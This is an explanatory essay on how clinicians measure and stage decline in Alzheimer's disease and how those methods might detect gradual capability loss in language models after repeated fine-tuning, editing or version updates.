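# Progressive decline in dementia as a model for detecting gradual capability loss in AI systems

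## What is being compared: dementia and repeatedly updated AI models

Doctors follow people with Alzheimer's disease by testing them repeatedly over the years. They work out how many points a patient loses in a year, place the patient in a named stage, and use both to plan treatment and care. Developers of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, repeatedly retrain the same model or correct its facts, and some of these changes remove abilities the model used to have. The comparison rests on the hope that the clinic's methods would also detect a slow loss of ability in a model.

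### Dementia, Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment

Dementia is a group of symptoms that many different diseases can cause. People with dementia lose memory, language, problem-solving and other thinking abilities badly enough to disrupt daily life, and they get worse over time. About 57 million people had dementia in 2021, and nearly 10 million more develop it every year, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Dementia* (2026). It is more common after 65, but many people grow old without it.

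*2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* (2026), a yearly report from the Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, gives two further conditions for dementia. The symptoms must be a change from what the person could do before, and no other medical condition may account for them. Lifelong difficulty with numbers is therefore not a sign of dementia, but a retired accountant who can no longer follow her own bills may well have it, even if she still does sums better than her neighbours. A doctor also has to rule out depression, thyroid trouble, untreated sleep apnea, vitamin deficiencies and the side effects of medicines, which can all look like dementia and may clear up with treatment.

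Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia, accounting for 60% to 80% of cases according to the Alzheimer's Association and 60% to 70% according to WHO. It gradually damages and destroys the brain's neurons. Clumps of the protein fragment beta-amyloid build up outside these cells, and tangles of an abnormal form of the protein tau build up inside them. These changes begin about 20 years before anyone notices a symptom, and some people with these changes never develop symptoms.

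Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) lies between normal ageing and dementia. The person and their family notice a decline in memory or thinking, but the person can still manage everyday life. According to the Alzheimer's Association's *Mild Cognitive Impairment (MCI)*, the condition has several possible causes and outcomes. Each year 10% to 15% of people with MCI develop dementia, while others remain stable and some return to normal.

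### What an IQ score measures

An IQ score places a person among others of about the same age. The makers of a test try it on a large sample, set the average at 100, and set the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, at 15:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (person's raw score − average for the age group) ÷ (standard deviation for the age group)

About two-thirds of people have an IQ between 85 and 115. Because IQ is scored relative to others of the same age, someone whose raw performance slips with age keeps an IQ of 100 as long as everyone else of that age slips equally. A single score also does not show whether someone has declined. A person with an IQ of 85 may always have scored 85, or may have fallen 30 points, two standard deviations, from 115.

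Test norms also change. Through the twentieth century, each new generation did better on old tests than the sample used to set the norms, so test makers repeatedly raised the performance needed to score 100. A person whose performance stayed the same would have scored lower on the newer norms. The standard for AI models rises in the same way, but much faster. A model has no age group to be compared with, so the useful clinical comparison is between a patient's current and earlier performance.

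### How developers make and change a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple processing units connected to each other. The strength of each connection is called a weight, and the weights together determine how the model behaves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does better next time.

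Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of how models learn in sequence, divide the work into stages. In pre-training the model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. The training algorithm tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | all the tokens before it)

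Here T is the number of tokens in the text and P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half every time, the loss is 0.69, and if it gives one tenth every time, the loss is 2.30. After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, usually instructions paired with good responses. They then use people's judgements of the model's answers to adjust it towards what people prefer, a stage known as alignment.

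A saved copy of the weights at any one moment is a checkpoint. Anyone who has the file can run it again years later.

A model's weights are often updated after release. A hospital may fine-tune a finished model on its own records. A developer may use continual pre-training, which trains the model on large amounts of new raw text, because training a new one from scratch costs too much. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network's performance on earlier tasks drops sharply when it trains on something new. Chen and colleagues trace this problem through every stage.

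A developer can also change single facts in a model directly. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) defines such an edit as a question paired with the answer the model should now give. The editing method alters the weights to produce the new answer and, ideally, leaves everything else unchanged. In sequential editing, each batch of edits is applied to the weights left by the previous batch, so side effects can accumulate. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), the model then loses facts from earlier edits and its general language ability deteriorates, in bad cases until the model is unusable and further edits are pointless. Of all the ways to change a model, sequential editing most resembles a progressive disease.

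Developers measure a model's ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. One of the best known is MMLU, a long multiple-choice exam covering school, university and professional subjects. Benchmarks are imperfect guides, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's results on tests before release and its usefulness or risk in the real world.

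A brain with Alzheimer's loses neurons without outside intervention, but a saved model's weights stay the same however long they are stored. If a model's measured ability falls, the weights, the system around them, or the test must have changed. The surrounding system includes the developer's standing instructions, which come before every user's message, and the software that lets the model use tools. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, name changes in either as possible causes of lost answers. Companies that host models also route and split requests, which can make answers vary, though the effect seems small. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, ran Google's Gemini Flash models three times each over the same material, and the share of correct answers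 had a standard deviation of less than 0.1%.

### Three complaints that sound alike

"The model has got worse" can mean that it has lost a capability, that its behaviour has drifted, or only that competing models have improved.

Capability is what a model can do with a good prompt and full effort. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) reports clear cases of capability loss. Three of the five combinations of model and editing method fell to the level of guessing on MMLU after 1,000 sequential edits, using the settings published by the methods' inventors. The usual checks on editing missed this loss. The models gave the new answer to every edited question, and the test for damage to unrelated facts detected no damage.

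Drift is a change in behaviour over successive updates, whether or not the model loses any capability. Anand's gentlest method, which trains a small add-on to the weights, left the MMLU score of one open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same to four decimal places after 1,000 edits. Anand then asked the model about unedited facts, each with a passage that asserted an answer, and measured how strongly the model favoured its remembered answer over the passage's. This preference varied a good deal from fact to fact before editing, but the spread was 36% smaller afterwards, so the model distinguished less between cases where it should rely on its memory and those where it should rely on the passage. It also became worse at separating the questions it would get right from the ones it would get wrong, and random weight changes of the same size had almost no such effect.

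Anand says that this is not capability loss. That is debatable, because a model can surely be good or bad at weighing evidence, and a test of that skill would have shown a decline. The distinction between drift and lost capability depends partly on which tests people think to run.

A model does not lose any abilities when a newer one outperforms it. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3 in April 2024, and in Sheng and Lu's tests a small version of Llama 3 beat its predecessor by 29 percentage points on average. A copy of Llama 2 downloaded in 2023 still has every ability it had then. Similarly, a person's IQ score can drop because the test makers raised the norms, even if the person's abilities have not changed.

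### General gains and local losses

Successive frontier models, the most capable of their time, have mostly gained ability, so comparing them will usually not show an overall decline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes continued improvement, with leading systems performing at or above expert level on many professional and scientific exams. It also calls their abilities "jagged" because the same systems fail at some basic tasks.

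A higher average score can hide losses on individual questions. Sheng and Lu compared older and newer versions of small open models in six pairs, and the newer version scored higher on average in every pair, by between 4 and 29 points. They also looked for what they call negative flips, questions that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, answered howler monkey. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the older versions solved between 43 and 125, and the newer version in each pair failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. Each model had one attempt per problem, so some of these flips are probably due to chance. On multiple-choice questions, the flips were concentrated where the old model had been unsure, but that pattern mostly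 disappeared on the programming tasks.

A loss in one function can be all that matters to people who depend on that function. Search engineers now use language models to grade, from 0 to 3, how relevant a passage is to a query, a job that human assessors used to do. Yu and colleagues kept the grading prompt fixed and changed the model. With a prompt called UMBRELA, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade 55.8% of the time on one collection of queries, while the newer GPT-5 Mini matched it 35.6% of the time. Yu and colleagues report that, across two collections, the newer model got 28% of the older model's correct judgements wrong. But their accuracy figures only add up if the 28% is a share of all judgements, which would mean the newer model got nearly half of the older model's correct judgements wrong.

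It is less clear whether GPT-5 Mini had lost a capability. With another prompt, EXAM, which breaks the grading into set questions about the passage, the newer model did better than the older one, 45.1% against 39.0%. That suggests the fixed prompt no longer suited the model. But 45.1% is well below the 55.8% that the older model reached with UMBRELA, and nobody knows how the newer model would have done with a third prompt. Either way, a team that had built its pipeline on UMBRELA would have had a worse grader.

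### The proposal, and what it takes for granted

A developer might set an alarm to go off when a new version of a model scores two points below the last. If each monthly update lowers the model's arithmetic score by half a point, the model will lose six points in a year without setting off the alarm. The best reason to borrow from medicine is its long experience with this kind of gradual decline.

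The proposal is to have evaluators test a system on a fixed set of tasks before the first update and again, under the same conditions, after each update. They would then estimate a rate of decline, measured in points lost per year for patients and in points lost per update or per amount of training for models. If the first score is S₀ and the score after k updates is Sₖ, the average rate per update is (S₀ − Sₖ)/k. They would also assign the system a stage, a band of severity defined by what the system can no longer do, which people who never read benchmark tables can understand. They would decide in advance what to do at each threshold: test more closely, stop the updates, go back to an earlier checkpoint, or withdraw the system.

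Clinics already tie decisions to stages and schedules. The Alzheimer's Association advises a new evaluation every six months for anyone with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), and American regulators have approved lecanemab and donanemab, which slow Alzheimer's disease, only for people with MCI or mild dementia. Some researchers have proposed parts of this approach for AI, calling for routine "cognitive health checks" of models, and others have given chatbots the MoCA, a short clinical test of cognition.

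Measuring decline requires a known baseline. Doctors often first meet a patient after the decline has begun, and have to ask relatives what the person used to be like. A developer who kept the old checkpoint can still test the earlier model directly, but a customer who uses the model through a company's servers may have only old test results, or none. It also has to be clear that the newer model is an updated version of the older one, whereas a doctor can assume the patient is the same person. Qwen3-8B, for example, has wider internal layers than Qwen2.5-7B, so it cannot simply be the same weights after more training. If Qwen3-8B scored lower, that would be a difference between two separate models, and it could not be used to calculate a rate of decline for either.

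The test also has to stay comparable, which is difficult, as the results from the two grading prompts show. The wording of the prompts stayed the same, but the model's response to it changed, so measured performance collapsed with one prompt and improved with the other.

A rate and a stage describe a decline, but the remedy depends on the cause, which is often uncertain even in patients. The Alzheimer's Association cites an autopsy study of 447 older people believed to have had Alzheimer's dementia when they died. Only 3% had the brain changes of Alzheimer's alone, while 82% also had those of at least one other type of dementia, and 15% had a different type altogether. The developer of an AI model can at least look up what went into each update, if someone kept the records.

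The comparison depends most on the assumption that decline follows a regular course. A rate of decline estimated from past tests is useful only if decline continues at a similar rate, and stages are useful only if systems pass through them in order. Alzheimer's disease does get worse, but the pace differs from person to person, and patients have good days and bad days. Models may be even less regular. When Yu and colleagues ran the EXAM prompt on successive small Qwen models, agreement with the human grades fell from 47.9% to 15.2%, then rose to 56.4% in the next version. These were separate releases, so the scores do not show how a single system changed over time. But an engineer who extrapolated from the first two scores would have expected agreement to fall to zero in the next model, which was actually the best of the series.

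## How fast ability falls in Alzheimer's disease

There is no settled figure for how many IQ points people with Alzheimer's disease lose each year, although IQ would be the easiest measure for most readers to understand. Researchers who follow patients for years mostly use other scales, and those who have repeated IQ tests report which abilities fail first or fastest. Converting results from the other scales into IQ points gives a yearly loss of under three points in one group of patients and almost nine in another.

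### Repeated IQ tests

*A longitudinal study of reading ability in patients suffering from dementia* (Paque and Warrington, 1995) followed 57 patients with possible or probable Alzheimer's disease or similar conditions, and compared their results over time on a shortened version of a standard adult IQ test and a test of reading aloud. The IQ test measures verbal IQ with tasks such as explaining what words mean, and performance IQ with tasks such as copying a pattern with blocks. IQ fell faster and further than reading ability, which clinicians use to estimate a patient's earlier ability. Reading also declined gradually, apparently because of the patients whose verbal IQ was lower than their performance IQ.

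That comparison does not give a yearly rate, which requires both the number of points lost and the time taken. A fall of 15 points, for example, is ten points a year if it took eighteen months, but five if it took three years. Repeated testing also tends to leave out the patients who decline fastest, because they may become too ill to take the later tests.

In *The natural history of Alzheimer disease*, Godbolt, Cipolotti and colleagues repeatedly tested 19 people with an inherited form of the disease over one to ten years. Eight had no symptoms when first tested. General intelligence and memory declined early, in some people before symptoms appeared, while spelling, naming and perception were preserved until late in the disease. These results show the order in which abilities decline, but not how fast. They also show a weakness of IQ as a measure of decline, because an IQ score combines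 abilities that fail at different times. A five-point drop in the second year of the illness may reflect the loss of quite different abilities from a five-point drop in the eighth.

### Converting other scales into IQ points

Most long-term studies give people several tests and express all the results in standard deviations above or below a group's average. One standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ scale, so multiplying a loss in these units by 15 gives a rough equivalent in IQ points.

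*Person-specific paths of cognitive decline in Alzheimer's disease* (2000) covers 410 people with the disease, who took 17 tests at up to five yearly visits. Their combined score fell by an average of 0.57 standard units a year, or about 8.6 IQ points at 15 points per unit. The 95% confidence interval for this average is 0.51 to 0.62 units, or 7.7 to 9.3 points.

A study of older people on the South Side of Chicago found a much lower figure. Robert Wilson of Rush University Medical Center and colleagues examined 1,158 people, about half of them African American, and diagnosed Alzheimer's in 149, mild cognitive impairment (MCI) in 395 and neither in 614. They then gave brief tests every three years, for an average of five and a half years. According to Medical Xpress' *Cognition Declines Four Times Faster in People With Alzheimer’s Disease* (2010), the people with Alzheimer's declined more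 than four times as fast as those with no impairment, and the people with MCI more than twice as fast. The unimpaired group lost 0.042 units a year and, according to a second Medical Xpress report (2010), the Alzheimer's group lost about 0.17. These losses are equivalent to about 0.6 and 2.6 IQ points a year.

Part of the gap between 2.6 and 8.6 comes from who was in each study. Wilson notes that most knowledge of the disease's course comes from people who attended clinics, who are unlikely to represent its full range. Patients usually come to a clinic after their difficulties have become serious enough for someone to seek help. The Chicago researchers started with people who did not have dementia and examined them five or six years later, so their patients had developed Alzheimer's recently and many were probably still in the early, slower stage. At the start of the repeated tests, the Alzheimer's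 group scored one standard unit below the unimpaired group, equivalent to 15 IQ points.

The rest of the gap may come from the unit, because a standard unit is the standard deviation of scores in the reference group. Suppose a patient loses four words on a memory test. If the standard deviation is four words, the patient has lost one unit, but if it is eight words, the patient has lost only half a unit. A community sample that mixes healthy and ill people tends to have a wide spread of scores, which makes any loss look smaller.

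*Longitudinal Study of the Transition From Healthy Aging to Alzheimer Disease* (Johnson, Storandt and colleagues, 2009) measured decline in units based on the first scores of 310 volunteers in St Louis who stayed free of dementia. Another 134 volunteers, who did develop dementia, lost 0.32 units a year from about two years before diagnosis, and the yearly loss kept growing.

| Group | Standard units lost a year | Multiplied by 15 | Source |
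|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, no impairment | 0.042 | 0.6 | Medical Xpress |
| Chicago, Alzheimer's disease | about 0.17 | about 2.6 | Medical Xpress |
| St Louis, from two years before diagnosis | 0.32 and rising | 4.8 and rising | Johnson and colleagues |
| 410 people with Alzheimer's disease | 0.57 | 8.6 | *Person-specific paths of cognitive decline in Alzheimer's disease* |

Even with the right reference group, multiplying by 15 is crude. When researchers average several standard scores, the average varies less from person to person than each test does, because people who do badly on one test often do better on another. For k tests whose scores correlate with each other at r on average:

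standard deviation of the average = √((1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k)

If 17 tests each have a standard deviation of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.4, their plain average has a standard deviation of 0.66. The makers of an IQ test rescale the total so that its standard deviation is 15. If the 17-test score was such an average, a fall of 0.57 units would be 0.86 of a standard deviation, or 13 IQ points instead of the 8.6 obtained by treating one unit as a full standard deviation.

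A true IQ score also compares people with others of their own age, who are declining too. For the Chicago data, that means subtracting the unimpaired group's yearly loss of 0.042 units from the Alzheimer's group's 0.17, which leaves about 1.9 IQ points a year. Anyone who quotes a yearly IQ loss for Alzheimer's disease has to say which patients it describes, which group set the scale, and whether it allows for normal ageing.

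### Points on a clinic's test

Doctors more often use the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test of memory, attention, language and awareness of time and place, scored out of 30. The 410 patients lost an average of 3.26 points a year. *Rates of Cognitive Decline in 100 Patients With Alzheimer Disease* (Miyakawa-Liu, Feehan and colleagues, 2022) reports a loss of 2.43 points a year at a hospital in New Orleans, compared with an average of 3.3 in a pooled analysis of earlier studies and 1.52 at a clinic in Shanghai.

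All these studies used the same 30-point test, so the reference group cannot explain the differences. Miyakawa-Liu and colleagues suggest that their patients did better because they all had insurance and specialist care, and most were married and presumably had help at home. Patient selection probably matters too, since people too impaired to take the test could not enter the New Orleans study.

Ability falls faster in people whose illness is more severe at the start. Pieter van der Veere of Amsterdam University Medical Center and colleagues studied 961 people whose brains contained the amyloid clumps typical of Alzheimer's. According to the American Academy of Neurology's *Can We Predict How Fast Cognitive Decline Will Occur with Early Alzheimer’s?* (2024), the average score of those who started with MCI fell from 26.4 to 21.0 over five years, about 1.1 points a year, while the average for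 those who started with mild dementia fell from 22.4 to 7.8, about 2.9 points a year.

Some of that difference may be due to the test. Godbolt and colleagues found that the MMSE was not sensitive to early disease. Its questions are easy for a healthy adult, so a person can lose much of their ability before getting many of them wrong. At the low end of the scale, someone who scores 2 can lose only two more points, however much worse they become. A patient whose brain deteriorated at a steady pace could therefore have an MMSE score that fell slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

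### Decline before diagnosis

Studies that use harder tests also find that decline speeds up. *Cognitive decline in prodromal Alzheimer disease and mild cognitive impairment* (2011) follows older people who had no dementia at the start, with yearly tests for up to 16 years. In the 462 who developed Alzheimer's disease, overall decline became more than 15 times as fast five to six years before diagnosis. People who did not develop the disease declined little.

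That multiple depends heavily on how slow the earlier decline was. If someone's yearly loss rises from 0.01 units to 0.15, it has increased fifteenfold. If the earlier loss was really 0.005, a difference too small for most tests to detect, the increase would be thirtyfold. The date when decline sped up and the later rate are more informative. For example, people who developed the kind of MCI that mainly affects memory had been losing 0.102 units a year, or about 1.5 IQ points by the rough conversion, for more than six years before that diagnosis.

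Different abilities begin to decline faster at different times. Hall, Ying and colleagues (2001), in *Estimation of bivariate measurements having different change points*, analysed people in New York's Bronx Aging Study who developed Alzheimer's. Their memory began to decline faster seven to eight years before diagnosis, and their performance IQ slightly more than two years before. Someone who tracked these people by performance IQ alone would have missed about five years of accelerated memory loss. Similarly, in a separate study in Baltimore, memory turned downwards seven years before diagnosis, and executive function, the ability to plan and switch between tasks, began to decline faster two to three years before.

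In St Louis, Johnson and colleagues found a different order. Visuospatial ability, the skill of working with shapes and positions, began to fall faster three years before diagnosis, and verbal memory only one year before. Most of their visuospatial tests had a time limit or measured speed, so the early change may have been a loss of speed. That would also fit Godbolt and colleagues' finding that perception lasts until late in the disease.

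The verbal memory score in St Louis combined recall of new material with general knowledge and naming, which tend to last longer. When Johnson and colleagues looked separately at a test of learning word pairs, the turning point moved back to four years before diagnosis. Their main analysis could not have detected a turn at seven years, because they had too few observations to try any point earlier than four.

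Analyses of the same people on the same test can disagree about when decline speeds up. Johnson and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bronx study that found memory decline speeding up five years before diagnosis, rather than seven or eight. The evidence that decline speeds up before diagnosis is strong because it comes from several groups of people and many tests, but the exact year is much less certain.

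### Change-point models and straight lines

Researchers find these turning points with a change-point model, sometimes called a broken-stick model. It joins two straight lines, a shallow one and a steep one. If S₀ is the person's first score, a the slow yearly loss, b the fast yearly loss, and c the time of the change, the expected score after t years is:

before the change: S(t) = S₀ − a × t

after the change: S(t) = S₀ − a × c − b × (t − c)

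A straight-line model has only one rate, r, so its forecast is S(t) = S₀ − r × t at every age. To choose between this model and the broken stick, researchers fit the broken stick with many values of c, keep the best fit, and check whether it improves on the straight line by more than chance would explain. In St Louis, the straight line best described the people who stayed healthy. The broken stick was better for those who developed dementia, but their decline kept accelerating after the break, so even a straight second piece was too simple.

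A hypothetical patient starts at 100 on an IQ-type scale, loses 0.15 points a year for five years, and then loses 2.25 points a year, fifteen times as much. After five years the score is 99.25. A doctor who assumes at that point that the early rate will continue forecasts 98.5 at year ten, but the actual score is 88.

By year seven the patient's score has dropped to 94.75. A straight line from the first test to this one falls 0.75 points a year and forecasts 92.5 at year ten. That is 4.5 points too high, because the line averages the recent loss with the first five years, when the score barely changed. A change-point model that places the change at year five correctly forecasts 88.

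It is hard to tell that the change has happened. At year six the patient has lost only 2.25 points since the year before, which is within ordinary measurement error on many tests. At year four the change has not happened yet, and no model can estimate b from scores that reflect only a. Before their turning point, the people in St Louis who later developed dementia had been declining no faster than those who stayed healthy, so the slope of the early decline did not predict the later decline.

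The published turning points don't solve this problem, because researchers count them backwards from diagnosis. A doctor can't work out when "seven years before diagnosis" was until the patient has been diagnosed. *Dementia trials and dementia tribulations*, a review of research methods, notes that time from diagnosis fits the data better than age does, but only if researchers know accurately when the diagnosis was made.

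Most change-point studies assume that everyone reaches the change point at the same time, which the review also describes as a strong assumption. Suppose one patient reaches it eight years before diagnosis and another two years before. Their average score falls gently from eight years and more steeply from two, a course neither patient followed. With hundreds of patients, the average becomes a smooth curve even if each person's decline has a sharp corner. Newer methods estimate a separate change point for each person, but they need many tests per person to do so.

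If an AI model can decline in the same two-part way, ten updates that each cause a similar small loss are not good evidence that the eleventh will too. An evaluator would have to test often enough to catch a change in the rate of loss.

### Predicting the course of one patient

Average rates are also a poor guide to individuals because patients differ so much. In New Orleans, the average loss was 2.43 MMSE points a year, with a standard deviation of 2.82. If the rates followed a bell curve, about one patient in five would have gained points.

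Few of those patients can really have been recovering. Some had only two scores, which could be as little as six months apart. If a patient happens to score two points worse than usual on a second test six months after the first, researchers would calculate that as a loss of four points a year. So the spread includes both true differences between patients and measurement error, and two scores per patient are not enough to separate them.

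Some differences in how fast patients decline are real, however. The 410 patients varied substantially even with up to five evaluations each, and older patients declined more slowly than younger ones. PsyPost reports on a study of early Alzheimer's disease in which a statistical model sorted people into three courses, and one group stayed stable or improved slightly. An average rate for everyone would have wrongly predicted a loss for that group.

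The rate of decline depends partly on the underlying disease. *Disease progression in probable limbic‐predominant age‐related TDP‐43 encephalopathy* compares Alzheimer's with LATE, a condition of old age that involves a different protein and can be mistaken for Alzheimer's. The paper reports that, relative to healthy people, people with Alzheimer's worsened by 2.08 points a year on a test called the ADAS-Cog, and people with probable LATE by 0.81. A clinic with equal numbers of both would record an average decline of about 1.4 points a year, which fits neither group.

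Other explanations, such as smoking, are less certain. Smokers in New Orleans lost 3.50 MMSE points a year, compared with 1.54 for non-smokers. But on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), another short test scored out of 30, smokers declined slightly more slowly, by 2.07 points against 2.58. The MoCA difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers compared so many characteristics that they were likely to find an apparent effect even if none was real.

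Van der Veere and colleagues tried to predict how each person's score on a 30-point scale would change over time. The actual score was within two points of the predicted one for half of the people with MCI, and within three points for half of those with mild dementia. People with MCI lost about 1.1 points a year on average, so an error of two points equals nearly two years of decline. Those with mild dementia lost about 2.9 points a year, so an error of three points equals about one year of decline.

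The researchers also calculated that a hypothetical patient with mild dementia, a score of 21 and a certain amount of amyloid would fall to 15 in 2.3 years, an average loss of 2.6 points a year. At that pace, an error of three points would shift the predicted date of reaching 15 by more than a year in either direction. A drug that slowed the decline by 30% would extend the 2.3 years to 3.3 years (2.3 ÷ 0.7). That one-year delay is about as large as the uncertainty in the forecast, so the patient and doctor could not tell from the date alone whether the drug had worked.

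A yearly rate of decline is most useful in a trial with hundreds of patients, where the individual errors largely cancel out and a 30% difference between two groups can be clear. Researchers can use the rate to estimate how much loss to expect without treatment and how many patients they need. For one person, it is a starting guess that the doctor should revise as that person's own scores come in.

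Van der Veere says patients ask how long they can continue driving or pursuing a hobby. The models do not yet predict that, so even when a forecast score is accurate, doctors have to work out for themselves what it means for everyday abilities.

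## How clinicians divide the decline into stages

A stage describes what a person can no longer do in daily life, while a test score counts the questions they answered correctly on one day. Two people with Alzheimer's disease can therefore both score 21 out of 30 on the MMSE but be in different stages. One may still drive to the shops and pay the bills, only more slowly than before, while the other gets dressed only if a daughter lays out the clothes each morning.

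Stages are also useful at the beginning and end of the illness, where the MMSE misses much of the decline. Someone who already scores 0, for example, can still lose the ability to eat with a spoon. *Clinical dementia rating* (1997) makes this case for staging scales and calls them the "ultimate test" of a dementia drug. A drug has not achieved much if it raises a test score by two points but the patient still needs just as much help.

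### The Clinical Dementia Rating

The Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) is a widely used staging scale from Washington University in St Louis. The university's Knight Alzheimer Disease Research Center (Knight ADRC) publishes the forms and rules. A clinician interviews someone who knows the patient well, often a spouse or adult child, and then interviews the patient.

In the Knight ADRC's *Clinical Dementia Rating Worksheet* (2021), the questions for this informant are mostly about change. The clinician asks whether the patient's memory has got worse in the past year, whether the memory trouble would have interfered with the life the patient led a few years ago, and whether the patient can still deal with a leaking pipe. If the patient can't, the clinician asks whether the reason is trouble with thinking or something else.

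The clinician also asks the informant about one event from the past week and one from the past month, noting details such as the place, the time of day and who was there. Later the patient describes the same events, and the clinician scores each account for accuracy. This test is hard to prepare for because it draws on the patient's own recent life.

Other questions are the same for everyone. The patient has to remember a name and address for a few minutes, explain how a turnip and a cauliflower are alike, and work out how many quarters there are in $6.75. The clinician also asks how the patient would find a friend in a strange city. Looking in the telephone book earns the best mark, but each year fewer people will think of it, even if their judgement is good.

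The clinician then rates six areas: memory, orientation in time and place, judgement and problem solving, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care. A rating of 0 means no impairment, 0.5 questionable impairment, 1 mild, 2 moderate and 3 severe. Personal care has no 0.5 rating. The Knight ADRC's *CDR Scoring Table* (2021) describes the ratings in terms of ordinary life. For home and hobbies, a person rated 1 has given up the harder chores, one rated 2 does only simple chores, and one rated 3 does nothing significant around the house.

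A person gets points only for decline caused by failing memory or thinking. A man who has stopped cooking because of arthritis gets no points for that, and neither does a man who never cooked.

Suppose a retired bookkeeper comes to the clinic with her husband, and the clinician rates her like this:

| Area | What the clinician learns | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Forgets recent events often enough to disrupt her day | 1 |
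| Orientation | Muddles the order of events and gets lost in some places, but knows where she is now | 1 |
| Judgement and problem solving | Cannot deal with a bill or a small emergency, and behaves oddly in company | 2 |
| Community affairs | Does nothing outside the home on her own, but is well enough for her husband to take her to a party | 2 |
| Home and hobbies | Does only simple chores and has dropped almost all her interests | 2 |
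| Personal care | Washes and dresses herself when her husband reminds her | 1 |

The Knight ADRC's *CDR Scoring Rules* treat memory as the primary area and the other five as secondary. The overall grade equals the memory rating if at least three secondary areas match it. If three or more secondary areas are worse than memory, or three or more are better, the grade is normally the rating that most of those areas share. But if three are worse and two are better, or the reverse, the grade stays at the memory rating.

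The bookkeeper's memory is rated 1, but three other areas are rated 2, so her overall grade is 2, moderate dementia. If she had given up only the harder chores, her rating for home and hobbies would be 1. Three secondary areas would then match her memory, and her overall grade would be 1, mild dementia. A clinician who cannot decide between two neighbouring ratings has to choose the worse one, so doubt about whether to rate her home and hobbies 1 or 2 would be enough to make her overall grade 2.

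The sum of boxes avoids this jump. It adds the six ratings to give a total from 0 to 18. The bookkeeper's total is 9, or 8 with the better rating for housework. According to *DiAbot*, a 2026 paper on automated dementia screening, clinical trials increasingly use the sum to track change.

The sum can also show differences in the speed of decline that five broad grades would miss. *Longitudinal clinical, cognitive and biomarker profiles* (Llibre-Guerra, Iaccarino and colleagues, 2023) compared people who developed Alzheimer's before 65 because of an inherited mutation with people who developed it that early without one. More than ten years after the first symptoms, the sum was rising twice as fast in the inherited group (3.63 points against 1.82). But the sum does not show which areas are affected. A patient who scores 1 in all six areas has a sum of 6, and so does a patient who scores 3 in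 two areas and 0 in the rest.

Basing the overall grade mainly on memory suits the usual course of Alzheimer's, but produces odd grades when the illness progresses differently. If memory is rated 0, the overall grade cannot exceed 0.5 (very mild dementia). Someone with normal memory and orientation could be rated 2 for judgement, community affairs and home life and 1 for personal care, and still be graded 0.5. Their sum of boxes would be 7, only two points below the bookkeeper's. If memory is normal and only one other area is affected, the overall grade is 0, even if that area has the worst rating.

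### Two scales with numbered levels

The Global Deterioration Scale, which the psychiatrist Barry Reisberg and colleagues published in 1982, has seven levels, from no decline to the loss of speech and walking. Each level has one description covering memory, thinking and everyday life, and the clinician chooses the level that fits best. Choosing one level is quicker than rating six areas, but a person whose abilities have declined unevenly may only partly fit two different levels.

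The Alzheimer's Association's 2024 criteria number the clinical stages from 0 to 6. People at stage 0 were born with a genetic cause of the disease but have normal biological tests and no symptoms. At stage 1, those tests are abnormal, but the person still has no symptoms. At stage 2, the person has changed from their own earlier level for at least six months but still scores in the normal range on cognitive tests. The change need not be in memory; new anxiety or a loss of motivation can be enough if life events do not explain it.

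At stage 3, the person's test scores are abnormal and complicated tasks may take longer, but the person still does these tasks alone. Over stages 4 to 6, the person loses independence, first in tasks such as paying bills, then in basic ones such as dressing, and finally in all basic care.

Stages 1 to 6 apply only to people whose Alzheimer's has already been confirmed by biological tests, and a separate lettered scale grades the changes in the brain. The Alzheimer's Association's *Diagnostic Criteria Guidelines* page describes the criteria as intended for both clinics and research, but not as recommendations for clinical practice.

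The three scales line up roughly like this:

| Everyday life | CDR | Global Deterioration Scale | 2024 clinical stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No symptoms | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Small changes, normal test scores | 0 or 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Abnormal test scores, still independent | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Needs help with bills or travel | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Needs some help with basic tasks such as dressing | 2 | 5 | 5 |
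| Depends on others for basic care | 3 | 6 or 7 | 6 |

The labels are easy to confuse. Stage 4 of the Global Deterioration Scale is called "moderate" decline, but it roughly matches mild dementia on the other two scales. All three scales divide a continuous process into steps, so a patient may move from stage 3 to stage 4 when a son takes over the bills, even if the illness got no worse that month.

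### Everyday decline at each stage

People in later stages lose everyday abilities faster. *Decline in cognitively complex everyday activities accelerates along the Alzheimer’s disease continuum* (Dubbelman, Jutten and colleagues, 2020) combined data on 1,555 people from six groups of volunteers and patients. The researchers sorted the 982 people with abnormal amyloid using the 2018 version of the numbered stages, grouping stages 4 and above together. The other 573 had normal amyloid and normal cognition. Someone close to each person repeatedly filled in questionnaires about activities such as cooking, paperwork and keeping appointments.

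| Group | People | Average level at the start | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal amyloid and cognition | 573 | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Stage 1 | 120 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Stage 2 | 160 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| Stage 3 | 464 | −3.76 | −1.06 |
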